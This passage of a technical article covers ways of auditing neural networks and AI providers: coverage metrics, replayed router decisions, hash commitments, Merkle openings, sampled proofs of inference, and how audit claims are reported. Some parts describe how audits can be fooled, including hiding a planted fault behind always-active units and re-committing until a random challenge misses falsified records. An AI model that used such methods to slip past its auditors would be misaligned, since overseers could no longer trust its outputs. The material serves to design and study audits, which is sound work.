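Li tested 798 boxes, and every box that failed had at least one failed corner, so checking only the corners would have been enough to reject every failed box. Li still does not treat corner sampling as a proof. The units have thresholds and resets, and no theorem rules out a box whose corners all pass while a point inside it fails.

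The temptation to check only a few points is understandable, because it is faster. For boxes with two adjustments, the median times were:

| Method | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate four points | 0.017 ms | Four sets of weights |
| Simulate 25 points | 0.104 ms | 25 sets of weights |
| Certify with voltage limits | 0.158 ms | The whole box |
| Certify with corners and an error margin | 0.209 ms | The whole box |

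The last method also evaluates corners, but it does so on a linear approximation to the voltages. It can certify a box because it adds a margin that provably covers everything the approximation leaves out. A box that fails certification may still be safe, so Li counts a change in the spikes as established only when a simulation produces one.

### The share of neurons activated

Software testers often report statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. This measure is of little use for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) showed that ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code for each network tested. The paper proposed counting neurons instead, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this measure as the neural-network version of statement coverage.

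For a set of tests T and a threshold t, the neuron coverage is

(number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons).

The ten inputs activated at most 34% of the neurons in any of the networks. The full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. *DeepXplore* used the measure to guide a search for new inputs. It tried to find inputs that activated more neurons and on which several networks disagreed, because disagreement meant that at least one network was probably wrong.

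Other researchers soon proposed finer measures, several of which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines. They have different totals even for the same network:

| Measure | What counts as covered | Total for 160 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron whose output exceeds a threshold at least once | 160 |
| k-multisection coverage | One of k equal sections of a neuron's output range in training | 1,600 if k = 10 |
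| Boundary coverage | An output above or below a neuron's training range | 320 |
| Strong activation coverage | An output above a neuron's training range | 160 |
| Top-k coverage | A neuron among the k most active in its layer at least once | 160 |

Some coverage totals include cases that no input can produce. For example, if a ReLU's lowest output in training was 0, no test can produce a lower one. If this is true of every neuron in a network, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%, however many inputs the auditor tries.

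Activating a neuron once also doesn't show what it does on other inputs. In the absolute-value network, the tests x = 1 and x = −1 activate both ReLUs and reach 100% neuron coverage but miss the failure at x = 0.

A neuron that no test activates can still point to a fault. Each rival of the arithmetic network described earlier has two extra units that are active only on the one input it gets wrong. Tests that activate all 160 original hidden units but miss this input cover 160 of 162 units, or 98.8%. To reach 100%, the tests would have to include that input, which would expose the fault.

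However, someone can hide the same fault behind units that are active almost all the time. Let m be the number of the 21 input bits that match the chosen input. The extra unit in the first layer computes relu(m − 20), which is 1 if all 21 bits match and 0 otherwise. This can also be written as

(m + 1) − 21 + relu(20 − m).

A unit that outputs m + 1 is always active, and one that outputs relu(20 − m) is active whenever at least two bits differ. In the second layer, adding 1 to the signal keeps its unit active, and the output layer can subtract the 1. An ordinary input now activates all the added units, but the network is still wrong on the chosen input.

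### Evidence on neuron coverage since 2019

An early objection was that coverage is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons. It also reports that further inputs revealed unusual behaviour after coverage had reached 100%. The experiments with random inputs gave much higher coverage than those in *DeepXplore*, which had found that coverage varies greatly between networks and test sets.

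Researchers also questioned whether higher coverage indicates a better network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main result in its title. Testing a network thoroughly does not change it, so coverage could at most help developers find faults, which they would then have to repair.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argued that the thresholds and sections discard information, and proposed a measure called NLC that uses the neurons' exact outputs. NLC is larger when outputs vary more from test to test and when neurons in the same layer vary together. For a single neuron, NLC equals the variance of its outputs, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

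In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the first two are still in the set. The designers of NLC avoid such decreases by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if they come last.

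Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% when they changed the order of real tests. NLC also has no upper limit, so an auditor can't convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when testing is complete. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may still help programs search for varied inputs. Their review also describes a more promising measure, input domain coverage, which examines combinations of input features instead of neurons and correlates strongly with fault detection.

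Most of this research was on image classifiers. For language models, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary questions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) produce clearly different neuron coverage. This difference could help detect attacks, but it doesn't show that a test set with high coverage finds more errors.

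In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared inputs that caused errors in transformers such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA with inputs that only contained random noise. Both raised coverage because both were new to the network, but the inputs that caused errors raised it by only 0.32% more. An auditor who sees coverage rise can therefore conclude very little about whether the new tests have found errors.

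Coverage was a better measure of variety. It generally rose with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure, and with the range of categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced slightly more inputs that fooled the model. Ren and colleagues report this gain as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another, and question whether it justifies recording so many neurons. The models they name are older and mostly much smaller than today's leading systems, so the results may not apply to those. As of late 2026, the evidence supports using neuron coverage to spot repetitive test sets, but gives little reason to treat high coverage as a sign of few errors.

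### The share of recorded steps checked

Auditors can also check a share of the steps in a log. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies cascades, which send each question to a small, cheap language model and call a larger one only if the first answer seems unreliable. A program called a router decides when to make the extra call, and it is supposed to use only information the system has already paid for. If its decision also depends on the correct answer or the larger model's output, the cascade will appear to make better decisions than it could in real use.

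The simplest audit checks the log for contradictions, such as calls in an impossible order or costs that do not add up. This can't detect a router that reads hidden information without recording it, so the auditor also replays the router's decisions. Each replay keeps the router's random choices and everything it is allowed to see the same, but changes something hidden, such as the correct answer. If the router decides differently, it must have used the hidden information.

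The denominator here is the number of decisions that the auditor could replay in this way, on average 2.41 per log. The team injected faults of known kinds and measured the share that each audit found:

| Audit | Decisions replayed per log | Injected faults found | Time per log (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log checks only | 0 | 66.5% | 2.1 ms |
| Some decisions replayed | 1.36 | 98.4% | 3.9 ms |
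| All eligible decisions replayed | 2.41 | 99.8% | 10.7 ms |

Replaying 56% of the eligible decisions was almost as effective as replaying all of them. One likely reason is that a replay continues until the router would be allowed to see the changed information, so it can also expose a fault in a later decision.

The percentage of faults found depends on the mix of faults the team injected. In the main set, 768 of the 2,304 faults, or a third, were unrecorded reads of hidden information. Log checks found none of these and nearly all the others, so they found 66.5% overall. The same checks would have found 0% if all the faults had been unrecorded reads, and over 99% if none had been.

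Full coverage of the decisions can also miss an entire kind of fault. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues built routers that changed their decision only when two hidden items changed together. Replays that changed one item at a time found none of these faults. Adding replays that changed both items found 99.3% of them. The team knew which replays to add because it had designed the fault, but an auditor facing an unknown system doesn't know which combinations to try.

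Faults from real software are better evidence, and the full audit found 127 of 128, compared with 100 for the log checks alone. But the team had selected those 128 from 171 candidates, leaving out 17 that it could not reproduce, 11 duplicates, 9 without enough recorded data for a replay and 6 of a kind that the audit was not meant to detect. An auditor of a new system cannot leave out the faults that are hard to replay. The audit could find a much lower share of the faults in such a system, and nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many faults the system has.

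## What does a hash of the outputs prove?

The last line of the invented audit record is a 32-byte SHA-256 digest of the network's 20,000 outputs. The auditor can publish the digest on the day of the test and the list of outputs later. Anyone can then hash the list and confirm that it is the same list the auditor had that day.

### Why the auditor cannot swap the list

This only works if the auditor can't find a second list with the same digest. Such lists exist, because there are far more possible lists than digests. But nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 digest, and the best known general search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A billion computers that each tried a billion lists per second would need about ten trillion years.

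Cryptographers call a commitment binding if its author cannot, in practice, replace the original with something else undetected. No theorem rules out a fast way to find a different list of outputs with the same hash, so even the claim that the list hasn't changed depends on an assumption about computing power.

### Why short outputs need a salt

A digest doesn't necessarily keep the outputs secret. Suppose two auditors test the network separately and exchange digests before sharing their outputs, so that neither can copy the other's results. If the first auditor hashed a single output byte, the second can hash all 256 possible bytes and see which one matches.

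Hashing the full list is hardly safer, because its contents are predictable. An auditor who knows the inputs can calculate the 20,000 correct answers and hash them. If the hashes match, the network made no errors. If exactly one output is wrong, there are 20,000 × 255 = 5.1 million lists to try, which takes a computer a few minutes.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the first auditor adds to the list before hashing and keeps secret until publishing the list. Someone who guesses the list then also has to guess the salt, and a 256-bit salt has too many possible values to search.

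### What a match establishes

A matching digest shows that two lists of outputs are identical, but not that the outputs are correct. If the network computes 200 + 100 modulo 256 as 45 instead of 44, the list contains the 45, and every exact copy of it has the same digest.

A matching digest also doesn't show that the network produced the list. An ordinary program can calculate the correct answers without running any network, and its list has the same digest as a perfect network's. Untested inputs don't affect the digest, so the 307,680 faulty rivals that this audit would miss all have the same digest as the correct network.

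A reader who has the weights and the inputs can rerun the network and hash the new outputs. If the digests match, the network does produce the listed outputs, whether or not the auditor ran it. The reader still has to compare the outputs with the specification to find out whether they are right.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. Changing one output changes about half of the digest's 256 bits, and so does changing every output, so the digest doesn't show how far apart the lists are.

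### Honest reruns that do not match

The arithmetic network's sums never need rounding, so an honest rerun gives the same digest on any hardware that meets the conditions of Theorem 1. A language model's sums do need rounding, and the order of addition can change between runs because servers batch requests from many users and the GPU software divides the work according to batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. In a batch of one, two processors each add one pair, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). A batch of four has enough work for each processor to compute whole sums, adding the numbers from left to right. If a is 2²⁴, b is 0, and c and d are both 1, the two float32 results differ by 2, as in the earlier example.

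Rounding differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial language models give varying answers even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the highest-scoring token. The main cause, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025), is that server load varies, which changes the batch size. Some models also send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that this choice can depend on other users' text in the same batch.

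Engineers can fix the order, but this makes the model slower. One method is batch invariance, which means using the same order for every batch size. In a test with 32 requests, Zhao and colleagues found that it raised the time for each step of text generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the throughput of all 11 requests in its batch by 56%.

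CoRun, the system that Zhao's team built, processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. As a result, the fast standard routines nearly always add numbers in the same order, and the team replaces or restricts the few that don't. A step takes 32.6 milliseconds, and overall throughput is 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant routines.

CoRun's guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different GPU designs may use different routines for the same task, and that their matrix units differ in how they handle extra digits. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the serving software must also be repeatable, because it decides which tokens and stored results the routines receive.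 *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in float32, which shrinks rounding errors without removing them.

A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless both runs used a repeatable setup. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) ran a small language model repeatedly on the same input and the same GPU, and four of 20 repetitions produced different text from the first run. Auditors could accept results that differ within a set tolerance, but they would need the results themselves, because similar results have unrelated hashes. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn that a dishonest provider could hide small changes within the tolerance.

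### Opening one record out of many

A reader needs the whole list to check one entry against an ordinary digest, but not to check it against a Merkle tree. Suppose a provider has 1,000 records of a computation and pads the list to 1,024. It hashes each record with a separate salt, joins the digests in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, is left, which takes ten rounds. Publishing the root commits the provider to every record and its position.

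To open record 300, the provider reveals the record, its salt and ten other digests, one for each round. The reader hashes the record with its salt, combines the result with the first of the ten digests, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the last digest equals the published root, record 300 is the one the provider committed to. The ten digests take up 320 bytes. One of them belongs to the neighbouring record, so each record needs its own salt to prevent the reader from guessing a short neighbouring record from its digest.

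The tree can also locate a disagreement. If two servers publish different roots for the same computation, an auditor compares their digests for each half of the tree, picks a half where they differ, and repeats the process within it, reaching a differing record after ten comparisons. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol of this kind, which lets an auditor settle a dispute between two servers, at least one of which is honest, without repeating the whole computation.

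### Commitment, challenge, opening

With only one server, the auditor can open some records at random and redo those steps. The provider has to commit to all the records before it learns which ones the auditor will open. Otherwise the provider could do only those steps honestly and invent the rest.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 records are wrong and the auditor opens 100. In general, with N records, k of them wrong, and s opened without repeats, the chance of finding at least one wrong record is

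1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. In this example, the chance of missing all ten is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.347,

so the auditor finds at least one with a probability of about 65%. With only one wrong record, the probability is 10%. Raising it to 95% takes about 260 openings for ten wrong records and 950 for one.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong record after opening it. However, Xia and colleagues write that "a valid hash alone does not certify execution". The Merkle tree only proves that the provider committed to the record, so the auditor still has to repeat the step or check it another way.

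Their system audits companies that train language models for clients. The company commits to a record of every training step and regularly saves the full training state, so the auditor can repeat chosen steps from a saved state. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the formula gives a 5.00% chance of detecting at least one invalid step when there is one, 22.83% when there are five and 40.85% when there are ten.

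In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia's team planted three faults in 100 training steps. The random challenge selected ten steps to check. The auditor accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the recorded size of the weight update was zero but the rerun produced about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. The repeatable arithmetic also slowed each training step by 13% to 77% in the team's measurements.

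The team's auditor samples steps with unusual records more often. When the planted fault was a wrong learning rate, this reduced the median audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another, compared with uniform sampling with the same chance of hitting a fault. When the fault was a skipped update, which didn't stand out in the records, the audit took 38% longer. The team decided how many steps to check using its knowledge of the planted faults, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

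A random challenge can fail if it depends only on the provider's own commitment. The provider can then prepare a false record, calculate which records the auditor would open and, if the false record is among them, change the commitment slightly and try again. Lim and Yong tried this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a sample that would detect the falsification 65% of the time. Finding a commitment that escaped detection took an average of three attempts, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

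The remedy is to accept one commitment per job and draw the challenge afterwards from a source the provider can't influence, such as the auditor's own random number generator or a public beacon, which publishes new random numbers at fixed times. Lim and Yong's software accepts such a challenge, but an outside service has to ensure that the commitment comes before it.

### Proofs that a computation took place

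Repeating a step requires the model's weights and suitable hardware, which customers of a commercial service rarely have. Cryptographic proofs of execution let them check the step without either. The provider expresses the calculation as equations and produces a short proof that the committed values satisfy them. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation, but producing the proof takes far more. Anchuri and colleagues say the overhead is typically at least a thousand times the original computation.

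Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only part of a run. They divide a language model into chunks, and the provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. After a challenge selects chunks at random, the provider proves those chunks plus the first and last, which connect the run to the customer's prompt and the published answer.

Proving all 47 chunks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, took 1,256 seconds. Proving seven chunks, five of them chosen at random, took 277 seconds, or 22% as long. But if one of the 45 middle chunks is false, the sample has only an 11% chance of including it, so sampling reduced the chance of detection more than it reduced the proving time.

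In the largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, the provider proved five of 163 chunks, three of them chosen at random. Generating the proof took 1,259 seconds, and checking it took 46 seconds without the weights. The sample would include a single false chunk with probability 3/161, or 1.9%, and raising this to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. Before the proof could start, the model's calculation took 13.5 hours, even though the run was limited to eight tokens. Lim and Yong work for a company that intends to use the method, and most of their timings come from single runs.

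Anchuri's team avoids these computationally demanding proofs. The provider commits to the output of every unit in the network. The customer picks a random output unit and recalculates its output from the committed values of the units that feed into it and the weights of the advertised model. The customer then picks one of those feeding units at random and repeats the check, working back to the input. The team had first considered checking single units at random, but two models' values often differed noticeably only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

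The provider's work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the method always detected a substituted model that behaved very differently. The formal guarantee covers only this kind of substitution. If a provider alters a single unit in a layer of N units, checking one path has at most a 1/N chance of catching it, which is about 0.024% when N is 4,096. The team tried three ways of forging the committed values and all failed, but it leaves protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

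*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an earlier system that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The developer first publishes hashes of the training data and the final weights, with a proof that training on this data produced these weights. A user can then ask a question that a program can answer, such as whether the data contains a certain copyrighted work. The developer publishes the answer with a proof that the program ran correctly on the same data and weights.

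The lowest costs were $10 for auditing a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but proving a training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. The models were small, and the figures date from 2024.

| Method | What a passed check supports | What can still go wrong | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
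| Sampled chunk proofs (Lim and Yong) | The chosen chunks of one run follow from the committed weights | A false chunk outside the sample | 277 s for 7 of 47 chunks, 1,256 s for all |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | The provider did not substitute a model that behaves very differently | A small, targeted change to the committed values | Milliseconds per query |
| Zero-knowledge audit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | The secret weights came from training on the secret data, and the answer to the audit question is right for both | Manipulated training data | From $10 or $108 per audit |

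Even a proof that covers every step of a computation depends on the assumption that nobody can break the cryptography, and it leaves a tiny chance that a false proof passes, so it is not an exact certificate in the strict sense.

### Correct execution of a faulty network

The larger gap is that a network can run correctly and still give wrong answers. Before its repair, the calendar network gave the wrong day of the week for every date. A provider could still have proved, for each date, that the network ran exactly as written.

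Lim and Yong came across a similar case. Their proofs require whole-number arithmetic, so they first had to convert TinyLlama's weights and calculations. An early conversion kept too few digits in the intermediate results, so the model produced nonsense. A proof that this version ran correctly would have been as valid as one for the repaired version. The proofs apply only to the converted model, which, after the repair, picks the same next token as the original at about 85% of positions in a standard text collection.

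Developers can prove a model's test results, as well as its execution, by including the test in the computation. A ZkAudit user could ask how many of 10,000 questions the secret model answers correctly, and the proof would guarantee the count. The usefulness of that count depends on the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a result certified on a fixed audit set may not carry over to fresh data from the same source.

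### A hash that accompanies a proof

*The Small Davenport Constant of the Heisenberg Group of Order 343* (Volkmann, August 2026) uses hashes alongside proofs of a general claim. It studies a set of 343 matrices whose products can depend on the order of multiplication. Volkmann gives 18 as the maximum length of a list of these matrices from which no selection, multiplied in any order, gives the identity, the matrix that plays the role of 1.

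One suitable list of 18 shows that this length is possible. The claim that no list of 19 works is universal, like the claim that a network makes no errors. Volkmann settles part of it with ordinary mathematics and exhaustive enumeration. The rest consists of thirty logic problems, each of which would have a solution if a suitable list of that kind existed. A solver found all thirty unsatisfiable and wrote a proof for each, and a separate checker confirmed every step.

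The published files come with lists of SHA-256 digests, which let readers confirm that they have the proofs Volkmann checked. If a proof contained an invalid step, its digest would still match the list, but the checker would reject it. Another solver might produce a proof of the same problem with a different digest, and the checker would accept it if every step were valid.

The thirty proofs establish the theorem only if the logic problems describe the mathematical question correctly. Volkmann therefore had separate software check the translation, including nearly ten million conditions that rule out lists already known to fail. Readers still have to trust the checking programs and the computers that ran them. AI systems helped write the search software and carry out the separate audit, and Volkmann does not claim that any outside mathematician has reviewed the work.

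## How should an audit be reported so that its measurements are not read as theorems?

Every line of the invented audit record is accurate, yet a reader could easily take "0 errors in 20,000 examples" to mean that the network makes no errors. Several recent papers try to prevent this by stating, next to each result, which claims it supports and which it doesn't.

### Results with their limits attached

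*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a faulty program that looks up words in a list of three, numbered 0 to 2, and should return a default value for any other number. A partial repair fixes only the numbers that are too high. The repaired program passes tests on 0, 2, 3 and 4, but for −1 it still returns the last word in the list. The specification covers the eight whole numbers from −3 to 4, so running all eight exposes the fault. An audit that ran only the four tests could correctly report that the program passed them, but not that it meets its specification.

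One of Lu's programs saves the results of its finite checks in a file, along with a hash of the source code, the domain of each check, and probabilities as exact fractions. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a faulty answer a quarter of the time. If three independent calls decide by majority, the probability of wrongly accepting it falls to 5/32, but if one acceptance is enough, it rises to 37/64. A reader can recalculate these fractions, whereas a figure like 0.16 could be an estimate from a sample.

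The paper also states that its finite checks don't show that one class of problems is harder than another, that a trained judge's confidence is well calibrated, or what an AI system outside the study can do. The main experiment compares two ways of searching for a program repair in 36,864 paired runs. The runs cover every reachable target under 16 fixed orderings, so the averages have no sampling error, but Lu does not extend them to ordinary coding tasks.

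A report also needs a label for claims that remain open. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for mathematical results and faster programs. The system treats each candidate as supported, refuted or unresolved, and keeps only the supported ones. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) warns that failing a sufficient check does not refute a claim, just as a verifier's "unknown" does not. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026) explains that its label "not established" describes the limits of the audit and does not mean that a capability is absent.

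### A ladder of claims

In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) arrange claims in order of strength. They ask whether training has found the best possible weights, those with the lowest loss, for a given network design and dataset.

The most basic evidence is a single witness, which is another set of weights with a lower loss. If the trained network has a loss of 0.30 and the witness has a loss of 0.25, the trained network's loss is at least 0.05 above the lowest possible loss. Anyone can confirm this by running both networks.

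On the next rung, the auditor runs a named suite of procedures for constructing a better network, and none succeeds. This shows only that the suite found no improvement within its budget and tolerance. It gives an upper bound on the network's distance from the best value only if a coverage theorem guarantees that the suite would have found an improvement at any larger distance. Two further rungs, each requiring its own evidence, concern whether the network's internal layers keep the information the task needs and whether a low loss means good performance in use.

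An audit report must name the suite it used, because a network can pass one suite and fail another. Yeganegi and his co-authors repaired 15 networks that remove noise from images, and all 15 then passed a basic suite. Three of them had one-bit weights in most layers, and only one of those three passed a fuller suite.

Coverage can matter far more than the number of procedures. In a test on handwritten digits, eight procedures that followed the network's structure gave an upper bound about 21,000 times the true distance. Twelve procedures chosen to cover all directions of improvement gave a bound typically 4.8 times the true distance.

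Claims about the arithmetic network can be ranked on a similar scale. The hypothetical audit supports claims up to the second level, that the network passed a test, while the complete check supports the claim that the network makes no errors.

### The assumptions behind each certificate

Even a claim with a proof can depend on assumptions that a reader would not guess. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, certifies calculations that software performs on a language model's output. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checks the proofs. The paper lists the assumptions behind each type of certificate and sorts them into four groups:

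- the basic axioms of Lean
- standard mathematical facts that are not yet available in a suitable form in Lean's library
- cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can find two files with the same hash
- judgments by trained models or people

Koomullil expects future work on Lean's library to eliminate the second and third groups, but no proof can eliminate the fourth. For instance, one certificate guarantees that the software releases an answer only if the retrieved documents contradict no more than a set share of it. The guarantee assumes that one model split the answer into the right claims and that another correctly judged whether each passage supports or contradicts them. Koomullil says the second model should be tested against expert labels from the same field, then retested every month and after any change of model or documents.

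### What reported costs can compare

Many papers now report the resources an audit used alongside its result. Li and Long list the calls, tokens, GPU time and dollars that their audits took, and they published all 88,794 recorded answers. Anyone can recompute the certificates from these answers on an ordinary processor in minutes. This repeats only the calculation, so it would not reveal a mistake in how the team collected the answers.

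*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that inspects private code and answers questions about it. The researchers tried it on their own code and reported how many question rounds, tool calls and minutes it took. Six complex questions took just over an hour, with at least five rounds each. These figures help someone plan a similar audit, but an answer that took ten rounds is not necessarily more reliable than one that took five.

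An audit may use less compute because it checks less. In one estimate, Xia and colleagues put a sampled audit of a training run at 1,484 GPU-seconds and a full audit at 29,563, about 20 times as many. Almost all of the difference comes from the sample containing only 5 of the 100 training steps. If one step were invalid, the sample would have only a 5% chance of including it. The team labels these GPU times as modelled, and one component as an assumption.

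Some savings also depend on what the researchers count. In Lu's experiment, one search method called the checker an average of 10.42 times instead of 1,094. The count excludes the work of filtering candidates before each call, so Lu warns against assuming that computing time fell by the same proportion.

Example counts have a similar problem. The 798 boxes in Li's study of spiking networks come from 57 cases, each tested at seven sizes in one and two dimensions. Li points out that the boxes are not independent samples, because the smaller ones lie inside the larger ones.

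### The invented record, rewritten

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give a useful test of whether a record supports a claim. Let E(r) be the evidence that a run r leaves behind, and c(r) the truth or falsity of a claim about it. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for all possible runs r and s,

E(r) = E(s) implies c(r) = c(s).

An audit record is sufficient for a claim if, whenever two situations would leave the same record, the claim is either true in both or false in both. A perfect arithmetic network and one with a single untested error can leave the same record, so the record is not sufficient for the claim that the network makes no errors.

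The table applies this test to the invented record. The first six rows add details that the original record lacked or only implied, and their values are also invented.

| Value reported | Statement it supports | Statement it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Model version: SHA-256 digest of the weights file | The results are about these weights | The results still hold after an update |
| Arithmetic: float32, rounding to nearest, TF32 and autocast off | The results hold for these settings | The network gives the same outputs in bfloat16 |
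| Domain: 5 operations on two numbers from 0 to 255, or 327,680 inputs | The coverage and the error limit refer to these inputs | The network handles the other 1,769,472 patterns of its 21 input bits sensibly |
| Sampling rule: uniform, without repeats, from a public random seed | The error limit is valid for this domain | The failure rate is equally low for the inputs that users send |
| Judge: an integer program, with results that wrap around at 256 | The program would have noticed any output that differs from its own | The program calculates what the user needs |
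| Stopping rule: 20,000 inputs, fixed in advance | The auditor did not stop early or restart because of a result | The auditor did not carry out other audits and keep them secret |
| 20,000 audited examples | The auditor compared 20,000 outputs with the specification | The network is right on the other 307,680 inputs |
| 0 errors | With 95% confidence, at most 47 inputs in the domain give wrong outputs | No input gives a wrong output |
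| 6.1% coverage | The network is right on at least 6.1% of the domain | Any one of the five operations is free of errors |
| 8 MB trace, at 400 bytes per run | A reader can follow the steps of each tested run | The trace proves something about untested runs |
| One SHA-256 digest of the outputs | The list of outputs has not changed since the auditor published the digest | The outputs are correct, or the network produced them |

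The report should state the confidence level with the limit of 47, because the limit does not pass Zhu and Chang's strict test. A network with 60 wrong inputs could produce the same record if the sample missed them all.

The rows also depend on one another. Without the domain and the sampling rule, readers can't calculate the limit of 47, and without the judge, they don't know what counts as an error. The timing of the sampling rule matters too. In their audit of model cascades, Hu and colleagues fixed the random seed that selected decisions for replay before they looked at which logs contained faults.

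Advance registration reduces the risk of secret audits. He et al. registered their claims before testing them, so readers can see which claims did not get a certificate. Zhu and Chang used software to commit to a list of 30 planned runs. When they withheld the final record of one run, the software marked the coverage as inconclusive. It can't detect unregistered runs.

### Do precise figures mislead?

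One objection to such tables is that exact numbers and long digests look like proof to readers who don't know what they measure. More figures can also make a report harder to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies audits in which an auditor checks a few randomly chosen claims in a text and approves it if all of them have support. If a text makes ten claims, one of them false, and the auditor checks five, the text passes half the time. If its author adds 70 true claims and leaves the false one in, it passes 94% of the time.

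An audit record can have the same weakness. A reader who spot-checks a few lines may confirm the file size and the running time without examining the sampling rule that the conclusion depends on.

Zhu and Chang's results support the objection in the case of digests and signatures. In simulated negotiations between AI buyers and sellers, they compared how many of 12 claims different kinds of records could settle. A generic signed log settled none of them. To calculate what a buyer gained, for example, a reader needs to know how much the buyer privately valued the goods, and the log left this out. Zhu and Chang's own format settled all 12, as expected, since they designed it for these claims.

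A reader can't repeat or dispute an audit without the details. A second auditor can't check the statement "Extensive testing found no problems", but can use the seed and the digest of the weights to run the same 20,000 inputs and report any difference. In the negotiation study, detailed records showed that two groups had used different rules for making offers, which invalidated the comparison between them. In another experiment, a safeguard seemed to improve the average result by 37.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the verdict was "inconclusive". The extra records added 0.021% to the models' running time and took up 9.9 KB per transaction.

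There is therefore a strong case for publishing the details, provided that each figure comes with the claim it supports. Comparing how much work audits took is a weaker reason, because two audits rarely count the same work. The padding problem is mainly a reason to put the conclusion first, followed by the lines it depends on, and to move file sizes and running times to an appendix. Guo and colleagues also include the claim and its scope in the final hash, so if anyone later broadens the claim, the document no longer matches the hash.

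Readers can misunderstand even careful wording. Zhu and Chang tested whether their own specification was clear and found that an independent reader could still misinterpret it.

### Exact certificates without their conditions

An exact certificate can also mislead if its report omits the domain. The claim "the shortest-path network is exact" is false for a node at distance 4,097, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues include the limit of 4,096 in the certificate. They also report their five new tax networks separately from the 25 exact networks, because they have shown only that those five stay close to the correct tax.

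The arithmetic belongs in the report for the same reason. *Exact Sparse Assignment with Costly Target Embeddings* (2026) tests a program that matches records from two databases using scores from a neural network, and certifies that its matching is the best possible. All 120 timed runs passed when the researchers checked each against the scores from that run. If they had used scores that the same network calculated in different batches, 45 of the 120 would have failed, although the largest difference was 0.0000025. The certificates were valid for the scores used in their own runs, but a report that just called the matchings "optimal" would have omitted that limit.

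Leaving out the specification can hide a more serious gap. One of Koomullil's certificates proves, without axioms, that each action of an AI agent meets written safety conditions. In a test with planted unsafe actions, software that enforced these conditions blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The other third got through because the written conditions did not cover them. "Formally verified agent actions" would accurately describe this software, but a buyer would probably not expect it to let a third of the unsafe actions through.

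A report can reduce this risk by listing the changes that would invalidate its proof. Lu proves that an agent with certain editing permissions can never produce a particular program, then lists the additions that would invalidate the proof, such as letting the agent use constants or negation. A certificate for the arithmetic network could similarly list a switch to bfloat16, any change to the weights, and any input that selects two operations at once.
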